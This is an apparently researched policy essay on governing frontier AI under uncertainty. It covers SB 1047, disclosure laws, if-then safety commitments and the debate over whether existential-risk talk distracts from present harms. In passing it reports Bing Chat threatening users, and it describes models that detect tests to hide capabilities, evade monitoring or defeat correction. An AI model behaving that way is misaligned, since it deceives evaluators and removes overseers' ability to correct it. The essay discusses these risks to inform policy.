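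Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, because some harms are easier to measure than others and companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that led to it. Companies also have a legal reason not to look for dangers. Lawyers commonly advise them not to put a product's risks in writing, because an injured customer could use the document in court. Unless the law requires such records, some of the evidence cautious legislators are waiting for will never exist.

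Casper and colleagues also accuse five of the 2024 article's authors of failing to disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, co-led the California report, which later recommended several of the disclosure rules that Casper and colleagues favour. Commercial ties are a reason to read an argument carefully, but they did not stop Li from reaching a conclusion many developers would find inconvenient.

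Most usefully, their reply distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to introduce reporting rules at once. They propose 15 rules and institutions of this kind, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and compulsory incident reports.

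By this standard, SB 1047 was mostly process regulation. Its protocols, assessments and audits would have produced some of the empirical evidence Newsom wanted. Only the rule against releasing unreasonably risky models was clearly substantive. Without that rule, Newsom would have found it harder to reject the bill for lack of evidence.

Such rules are meant to reduce q, so the two-step model can be used to estimate their value. If p is 10%, q is 20% and L is 46 times C, acting and waiting cost the same on average. If better reporting then cuts q to 10%, the average cost of waiting falls from C to 0.55C. The government should then wait and be willing to spend up to 45% of the cost of the full measure on the reporting.

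Process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible", which is fair, but an outside assessment needs scarce specialists and weeks of access. They answer that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They also consider the worry that reporting rules could lead to restrictions, which is close to what Sacks feared about voluntary testing in May 2026. They reply that restrictions would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. That is reassuring as long as officials judge the information fairly. An agency with the power to demand tests could also use it to delay a company that the government dislikes.

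### What early action can cost

The most obvious drawback of acting early is that it delays benefits such as new medicines. The length of the delay depends on the measure, from a month for a month of testing to possibly years for a ban.

A law can also target the wrong thing. SB 1047, President Biden's executive order and the EU AI Act all used the computing power used in training to help decide which models to cover. Around the time of the veto, developers began to improve models greatly by letting them use more computing power while they work on an answer, which a training threshold does not count. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then showed that developers could reach the same performance with less computing power. Newsom's warning about size was therefore sound. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to make it easy to change both what a threshold measures and where it is set. Casper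 and colleagues would still use computing power to decide who must register, because a mistake there means only some unnecessary paperwork.

Heavy rules may protect the companies that can afford to comply with them. SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million to avoid this, but the exemption created the gap Newsom complained about. Legislators cannot fully escape this trade-off, since any small developer they spare the costs of compliance might build something dangerous. Entrenching a few large companies is also a safety problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that when hospitals, banks and schools all rely on the same few models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once.

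Washington's main worry about acting early is that America could lose its lead over China. When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 whether he would support slowing AI down for safety, he replied, "Whoever wins AI wins" (The News International, *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*, 2026). That week Dario Amodei of Anthropic led a call for the industry to "pace the frontier", but he too thought the United States could slow down only if it did not let China catch up. He has long warned that authoritarian governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

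In Amodei's version of the argument, the lead gives the United States time to work on safety. Trump puts that lead at about a year. If he is right, 30 days of testing would use about a twelfth of it, while a pause of several years would use all of it unless China paused too. So the argument is a strong objection to a long halt by one country, but a weak one to testing or incident reports. "Whoever wins AI wins" also holds only if the winner can control the AI.

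Some critics think the AI race between the United States and China is the main danger. Analysts told CBS News, in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, that the two countries risked driving humanity "off a cliff". In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026), who is on the board of a political fund that supports AI guardrails, argues that both countries should make safety a shared priority. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) adds that an administration that treats technological primacy as a matter of national security can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

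A joint slowdown would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down, but each side would need to know that the other was complying. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, while Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving. China also has AI rules. Casper and colleagues found in February 2025 that it already required developers to register models, while the United States did not.

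### Building resilience instead

Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid the choice between restricting AI early and leaving society exposed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, their overall approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. They also call for governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal in itself. Some of their measures protect democratic institutions, and others build the technical and policy skills that defences require. They also favour measures that help however AI develops, and some that assume AI will stay under human control, according to a summary of the essay.

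In the two-step model, resilience makes L smaller, so a government can wait for evidence with less risk. Resilience also spreads the defence across many places. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call attempts to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands "brittle", because they depend on a single chokepoint and stop protecting anyone once the model is leaked or copied.

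They also object on principle to "extraordinary" government intervention. In Downes's summary, such interventions restrict people because of anticipated harms, limit the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal process of government. The last objection applies to emergency orders more than to a bill like SB 1047, which passed through a legislature.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience requires action from many more people than restricting a few AI companies does. They think governments neglect it partly for this reason and partly because the federal government is slow. They warn that if officials continue to neglect it, events may force them to adopt more onerous and less effective measures.

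Resilience also takes time to build, and Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents disagree with them most about how much time there is. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly through society, and forecasts a profound jump in capabilities within years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, thousands of hospitals and water plants can improve their defences as the danger grows. Attackers may have the new capabilities long before the slowest of those institutions have replaced their software if the critics are right. Even excellent defences would barely change L for a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

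### Commitments that take effect when a capability appears

A government or company can also make an "if-then commitment", deciding now how it will respond if a model reaches a particular capability. For example, a developer might commit to strengthening security, restricting access and monitoring use if tests show that its model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. People who doubt that models will reach that capability can support the commitment alongside people who expect them to, because the developer has to take these measures only if the tests show it.

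In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of which contain such commitments. Bengio and colleagues compare the frameworks as they stood that December. The responses in them range from a review to a halt.

| Company | If a model … | Then the company will … |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | halt further development until safeguards meet a set standard |
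| Anthropic | substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse | apply stricter security and deployment standards |
| Meta | reaches its "critical" threshold | stop development |
| Microsoft | reaches a "high" or "critical" risk level | carry out further review and add safeguards |

These commitments avoid action against a danger that never appears, but they do not affect q unless someone notices the capability in time. A model that can detect when it is being tested may hide the capability. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 suggests applying the safeguards unless tests rule the capability out. Requiring evidence that the capability is absent makes a commitment much more useful when tests are unreliable.

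The companies also write their own thresholds and judge whether they have crossed them. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to check a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. A company can be tempted to reinterpret its promise when a rival's progress makes it harder to keep. A law could set the threshold and the response in advance, but legislators would have to choose a threshold that next year's models do not make obsolete.

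Trump's order of June 2026 contains a government version of an if-then commitment. Companies can share new frontier models for testing, and if a model passes a classified threshold for cyber capabilities, the government gets exclusive access for up to 30 days, apparently so that it can secure critical infrastructure first, according to Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*. The scheme sets a threshold and a first response, but it is voluntary, covers only cyber risks and does not specify what happens if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous.

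### Which assumptions changed in 2026

Transformer argues that Mythos made it untenable to assume, as many opponents of regulation had, that models would never become powerful enough to threaten national security. Senator Ted Cruz, long dismissive of AI risks, began urging Congress to "address catastrophic risk", and the industry's campaign fund started to endorse regulation. The capability for cyberattacks has now appeared, but Mythos provides much less evidence about whether AI could cause extinction. An official who now accepts the cyber risk can therefore consistently keep a low estimate of p for loss of control.

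The warning about Mythos came in time, and Trump signed an order within two months of the announcement. But the warning came only because Anthropic chose to give it. OpenAI could not warn anyone before the attack on Hugging Face, because it learned of the attack from the victim. The probability q is also higher than the Mythos case alone suggests, because developers use models internally for a long time before governments test them, and some models recognise tests. If AI speeds up AI research, governments will have less time between a warning and the harm. Raising q from 20% to 50%, with p still at 10%, cuts the break-even loss from 46 times C to 19 times C.

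Politicians may not act on a warning. In September Garekar judged that significant safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. If that is right, governments are waiting for harm, and q becomes the chance that the first major incident is also the catastrophe. For cyberattacks, q is probably small, because a serious attack on one country's banks or hospitals would leave others time to respond. Nobody can confidently say the same about loss of control, because the first system able to defeat every attempt to correct it might leave no second chance.

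## The claim that existential risk distracts from present harms

The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Governments have limited money and staff time, and since 2023 critics have argued that talk of extinction makes them neglect people whom AI is already harming, such as those arrested because a facial recognition system confused them with someone else.

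People who make the claim don't always mean the same thing. Some worry about public opinion, and others about legislators' time or public money and expertise. Some suspect that companies use the subject to avoid rules on their current products. One of these effects could be real without the others, and each needs different evidence. A survey can show whether people who read about extinction care less about biased algorithms, but it can't show how a ministry spent its budget.

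Calling something a distraction also presupposes that it matters less. A minister who moves staff from work on fraud to work on loss of control may be setting sensible priorities if the chance of extinction is substantial, but any time spent on it is wasted if the chance is negligible. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the risk, and evidence that one concern takes attention from the other cannot settle that.

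### Four versions of the claim

Almost any harm looks small next to extinction, including misinformation, lost privacy and the displacement of creative workers. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) puts the point about public concern as a question: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" On this version of the claim, a sincere warning about extinction could distract from present harms just as a dishonest one could.

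The version of the claim about legislators' time addresses the objection that governments can worry about two things at once. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema article by four researchers, argues that people and institutions have limited attention as well as limited money. People also take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so public debate tends to focus on one subject. The article is mainly concerned that climate change, pandemics and nuclear war will lose out, but the same reasoning applies equally to harms from AI.

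The claim is also about who gets heard. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, argued that the extinction debate lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks and regulation. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, told Nature that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". If she is right, legislators might hold many hearings on AI and still rarely meet anyone it has harmed.

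The best-documented case about money and expertise comes from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and wrote that they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It thought the government had shifted too far towards a narrow kind of AI safety during 2023. That year ministers disbanded the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit for responsible uses of data. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, said ministers had wanted more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

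The new AI Safety Institute was due to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade, while the Centre's competition for ways to make AI fairer was worth £400,000. The committee also asked ten regulators about their staff. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces Britain's discrimination law, had no specialists in AI governance and no data scientists. It wanted some data scientists but had little money to hire them.

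These figures do not show where the money would have gone if nobody had worried about extinction. The committee asked first for more support for commercial opportunities, and equality was not its main reason for wanting the money. The immediate dangers it considered most pressing were cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation. It also wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, and warning signs for catastrophes, which it defined as events that would kill more than 1,000 people in Britain. Its report therefore gives ministers no good reason to ignore dangerous capabilities.

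The committee thought existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years and were highly unlikely to do so within ten. Stuart Russell had told it that language models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, an ability he thought a system would need to overcome human resistance. He could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. By 2026 OpenAI was training a model specifically for long tasks, so one of the gaps Russell had described had narrowed since the committee made its forecast.

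Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes a more measured argument, that existential risk must eventually be faced but that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks while money is short. That order of priorities depended on a forecast that now looks wrong. In July 2025 the commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. A year later, Anthropic estimated that AI was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. Scarce money should still go to the most urgent problems first, but it is harder to be sure which those are.

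Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender make the harshest accusation, that extinction talk helps companies avoid rules on their present products. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination and software that underpays workers. They argue that companies direct regulators to imaginary scenarios instead, using "junk science" that outsiders cannot reproduce. They consider the voluntary promises that AI executives made to President Biden in 2023 "toothless" and aimed at theoretical dangers. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender repeated the charge to the BBC, saying that companies were telling people to "look over here" to draw attention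 away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

Hanna and Bender also wrote that language models cannot reason, which is partly why they considered existential risk a fantasy. Mythos, a language model, has since found serious flaws in widely used software. But the present harms Hanna and Bender list do not depend on how capable the models are, since even a crude facial recognition system can get the wrong person arrested.

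*Nature*'s editors also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Some events in 2026 support this argument. Ratcliffe compared AI models to nuclear weapons while urging the CIA to adopt them faster. But Trump wanted to win the race while calling fears of extinction a hoax, so belief in AI's power can drive competition even among people who don't think it might kill everyone.

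The accusation that AI companies talk about extinction to protect themselves fits some companies better than others. In 2023, Nick Clegg, then at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, both argued that speculation about the future was drawing attention away from nearer problems. If talk of extinction simply protected AI companies, these two had little reason to complain about it. Anthropic may have gained publicity by calling Mythos dangerous, but it did not escape regulation. The US government examined Anthropic's plans more closely than OpenAI's, and later forced Anthropic to switch off two models.

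### What people thought after reading the headlines

The version of the claim about public concern is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

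Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate risks and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated some or all of these:

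- how capable AI is of causing existential risks, immediate risks and benefits
- how likely each is within the next ten years
- how significant its impact would be if it happened

In Study 1 (February 2024), Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about capability. In Study 2 (May), they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact. In Study 3 (June), they asked 4,800 Americans about all three. The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about existential risk. P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted figure corrects for the many hypotheses they tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

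| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
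| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Their concern about immediate risks mostly did not fall, and in Study 1 it rose. Hearing one frightening thing about a technology may make people more suspicious of it in general.

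The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Narrowly missing the usual cut-off for statistical significance is a poor reason to ignore it, especially since the distraction claim predicts this result. If extinction makes other harms seem trivial, people should still think biased algorithms are likely but care less about the consequences.

Study 3 repeated the question about impact and found a small rise that could easily be chance. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of 0.42 among those participants is very unlikely, though a fall of 0.1 is not. The earlier fall may have been chance, or it may have come from a difference between the studies. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, whereas those in Study 3 rated all the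 statements.

In Study 3, every group thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They also rated the impact of the two about the same, which is odd if one of them could end humanity. This suggests that a ten-point scale doesn't go high enough to record how much worse people think extinction would be.

Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms, but they did not test the effect of months of such coverage. Their participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly without choosing between them, whereas a minister with ten new posts to fill has to decide which team gets them. Ministers hear from lobbyists and their own officials as well as reading the news, and public concern does not translate directly into policy. In May 2026, for example, Trump postponed his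 order on testing AI models even though most Republican voters wanted models tested before release.

Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, welcomed the results and wrote that he had been "wrong" about it, having changed his mind more than a year earlier. Hoes and Gilardi had tested the effect on individual opinions. Narayanan distinguished this from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, which he did not think had occurred either. He argued that since Biden's 2023 executive order, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

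### What happened to laws, summits and grants

That executive order was the first major American AI policy after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, so it is a natural place to look for signs that they distracted from present harms. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the testing of powerful models, and Harris argued for this breadth in a speech that week. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had complained the same month that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts resources and legislators' attention away from existing harms. She nevertheless called the order "quite comprehensive".

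Congress did not drop present-day AI issues either. Between June and November 2023, members of both parties introduced bills on liability for AI-generated content, privacy, workers' rights, labelling, election interference, deepfakes and transparency. This is weak evidence against the distraction claim, because nobody knows how many such bills there would have been without the extinction debate, and introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time. Comparing the hours of hearings on each subject before and after the warnings would be a better test.

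The Bletchley summit fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international processes and national policies could handle best. This is somewhat reasonable, because a biased hiring tool harms people in one country, whose courts can deal with it, while an escaped AI system could harm people in many.

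This division of labour protects people only if somebody does the domestic half. In March 2023 the British government promised teams to help existing regulators deal with AI. In November, the month of the summit, regulators told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that they still did not know what form this help would take. The department later said the teams had 23 staff. The committee attributed the slow progress to "prioritisation choices". This is the best British evidence for the distraction claim, though governments are also slow to deliver on subjects unrelated to extinction.

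Private funders kept supporting organisations that work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three. In November, Harris announced the foundations' $200 million pledge. Grants can take months to arrange, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The organisations might also have received more without the extinction debate.

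Google search data show no general pattern of searches about present harms falling as searches about existential risk rise. From January 2022 to late 2023, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other links were too weak to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that no hidden factor affected both kinds of search, an unlikely assumption, and people search for copyright for many reasons besides AI.

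### Why Britain's AI institute stopped mentioning bias

When Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore every risk "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent. An official told the Lords committee that the institute would study societal harms and work with professional ethicists. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and his department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

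The reasons Kyle gave for this change had little to do with extinction, although it looks like a clear example of present harms losing their place in a body created because of fears about the frontier. In a letter to the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Computer Weekly quoted the same list from the department's announcement. Fraud and child abuse are present harms, and loss of control was not among the examples, so bias lost its place to crime and national security.

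Kyle maintained that little had changed. In a written statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), he told MPs that the new name reflected the priorities the institute's staff had "always focused on", and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, the £400,000 competition that the Lords committee had mentioned a year earlier. A small competition for inventors is not a substitute for a public body with its own testers, although another team can handle discrimination and may do it better than experts on weapons and hacking.

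The timing also suggests other motives. Three days earlier, Vance had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about safety, and the UK institute's new name dropped the word "safety". The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* cited the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government was concentrating on frontier AI in defence and national security.

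A supporter of the distraction claim could reply that the institute and its funding came from fear of extreme risks, and that security officials then inherited both. That is plausible, but the effect would be indirect. On this account, the extinction debate did not take anything away from work on bias in 2025, but it had helped to create an institution in which bias was easy to drop.

### The argument in premises

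Most versions of the distraction claim have appeared in newspapers, blogs and interviews, where nobody has to spell out every step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Discussion of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to aim their legislation at future AI.
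2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

Therefore, discussion of existential risk distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

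Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. The simplest explanation for the growth is ChatGPT, which could have both attracted investors and frightened researchers. The extra investment could also pay for work on present problems.

Executives are also prominent in AI policy debates, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that they have long been prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they have usually played down the danger. Their wealth and power explain their prominence better than talk of extinction does. Many signatories of the Statement on AI Risk did not share the executives' commercial interest. Warnings of extinction also strengthen the case for regulation, which an executive who favours self-regulation would not want.

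The evidence on how companies frame the debate is more limited. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased results from its image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline, which suggests that companies worry about present harms when those harms damage the brand. Whistleblowers also accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety. A company that wanted everyone to talk about future dangers would be unlikely to silence the people most likely to raise them. However, these are only two cases, and both predate Bender's 2026 complaint. Companies can also talk about distant risks in public while restricting what their staff disclose about current ones.

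Swoboda and colleagues note that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm.

The second premise assumes that concern about one risk uses up concern for another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, since a person who takes existential risk seriously has reason to examine many ways AI could go wrong. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from a model's training data helps against discrimination but might do nothing about existential risk. A regulator with one technical team would have to decide how much of the team's time to spend on such work.

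Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument fairly, but in a form that is easier to attack than it needs to be. They list four effects, and someone making the argument could drop three and defend the fourth. A person who cares only about staff and budgets could accept nearly everything they say about executives and investors and still point to the equality regulator without a data scientist. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", which is weaker than calling it false. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Readers should know about this affiliation, though anyone can check the paper's reasoning.

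### Harms that add up and remedies that serve both

Some researchers think the two concerns are less separate than either side supposes. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher whom Hoes and Gilardi cite, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. In a decisive catastrophe, a very powerful AI system destroys or overpowers humanity fairly suddenly. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance and repeated cyberattacks gradually weaken societies, until a shock they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

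In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) describe how this could happen without AI that matches human intelligence. They use "risk factor" to mean something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it couldn't end humanity itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons.

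One of their pathways begins with rivalry over AI. If two powers believe they are in a race, they may cooperate less, neglect safety precautions and invest in autonomous weapons. Each makes a war more likely or more dangerous, and the race also diverts money from other threats. Another pathway begins with governments using AI surveillance to learn more about their citizens and gain power over them. At the extreme, this could help make a dictatorship permanent.

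Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen show that such pathways exist, but not how likely they are to end in catastrophe. They also deliberately leave out the ways AI could reduce existential risk, such as by helping countries plan and coordinate a response. Almost any social problem could appear in a long enough chain of causes. Before treating disinformation as an existential risk factor, an official could reasonably ask how much it raises the chance of catastrophe, but nobody has a good answer.

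The case for shared remedies is easier to apply because a legislator can vote for them without deciding how likely extinction is. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would cover a hospital's faulty diagnostic software as well as a model that breaks into another firm's systems. Whistleblower protection helps an employee who has found discrimination and one who has found a dangerous capability. Outside audits and clear legal liability could also address both kinds of harm.

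Measures against present harms and existential risk overlap only partly. A test for racial bias in a lending model would not reveal that a frontier model can hide its abilities from testers, and strict security around model weights does not help someone who has been refused a loan. Even if one reporting law covers both, auditing each takes different skills, so the government still has to decide whom to hire to read the reports.

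Critics can accept much of this and draw a different conclusion. Researchers writing in Noema argue that working on present concerns would also counter longer-term existential risks, so governments need not organise policy around superintelligence. They think AI could cause millions of deaths, for example through an error in an automated nuclear weapons system, but that the cause is more likely to be a flawed system that is not very intelligent. In their view, people who fear extinction should join the campaign against present harms and military misuse instead of asking for extinction risk to be a separate priority.

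That answer works well for accumulative risk but less well for decisive risk. Keeping unreliable AI out of nuclear command is a good idea whatever one believes about superintelligence, but a government that did so would still not know whether a company's newest model can evade monitoring. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to *Nature*, objected to pushing that kind of question aside or into the distant future.

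Critics of extinction talk have another reason to be wary of the accumulative view. It makes present harms matter to policy because they might contribute to a catastrophe, and many probably won't. Surveillance and disinformation are part of the causal chains it describes, but it is hard to see how a payroll program that underpays cleaners, or an algorithm that keeps a family out of a flat, makes human extinction more likely. A government that ranked present harms by their contribution to existential risk would have little reason to address either. Hanna and Bender want policy to start from the people whom AI systems hurt, and those people deserve a government's attention whether or not anything worse follows.

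## What governments have done under this uncertainty

Since 2023, governments have tried or proposed four responses to not knowing what the newest models can do: strengthening hospitals and power grids against attacks of every kind, paying their own staff to test models, making companies report what they know, and forbidding models that are too dangerous. The last of these requires someone to decide which models are too dangerous.

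### Measures that need no test of a model

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would impose larger fines on those that neglect security. The reporting duty applies whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack, so it doesn't depend on knowing what any model can do. The bill would also help against ordinary ransomware, which is already causing harm. Its main gap is that it doesn't cover government services. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, ministers promised only to review whether it should, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

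President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 contains a similar measure. According to CSIS, the Treasury will run a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* could not see what expertise the Treasury had for this work, which CISA and NIST usually do.

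Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much blunter measure. His bill of 25 March, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop such construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors could check compliance by looking at building sites, without testing models. The bill also addresses present harms by requiring new centres to use union labour, avoid raising household energy bills, and get the consent of local people (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). But a shortage of data centres would slow medical research as much as dangerous work, and developers could still train models in existing centres or abroad.

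### Public money for testing

Britain's November 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government's announcement gives no breakdown, so quoting the full £500 million as spending on testing overstates it. A fifth of the new money would fund AISI for about 18 months at its current £66 million a year.

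Britain's AISI tests models that companies submit voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release whatever it finds. Chi Onwurah asked in her September letter for the House of Commons science committee whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Companies may well be franker with testers who cannot punish them. But a separate regulator could hold the legal power to demand access and leave the testing to AISI.

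American testing is voluntary too. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all have agreements with CAISI to test models for national security risks before release. Officials learn about models directly through this testing, but only about those that companies submit.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU

Disclosure laws require some of this openness. Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties, and a code of practice published in July 2025 offers companies one way to meet them. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to comply with the Act.

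| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 calculations; the main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Much the same | Training with more than 10^25 calculations, in most cases |
| Duty | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks; send the framework to the Commission; report serious incidents |
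| Enforcement | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

A developer knows its revenue and how much computing power it uses before anyone tests the model, so governments can use these figures to decide which developers to regulate without knowing what the model can do. The rules then give officials information they would otherwise lack. California's rules make information public, although companies may redact trade secrets and security details. The EU's rules mainly inform the regulator, which sees more than the public does in California.

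The laws largely avoid defining a dangerous capability and leave companies to set the thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the relevant clauses. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

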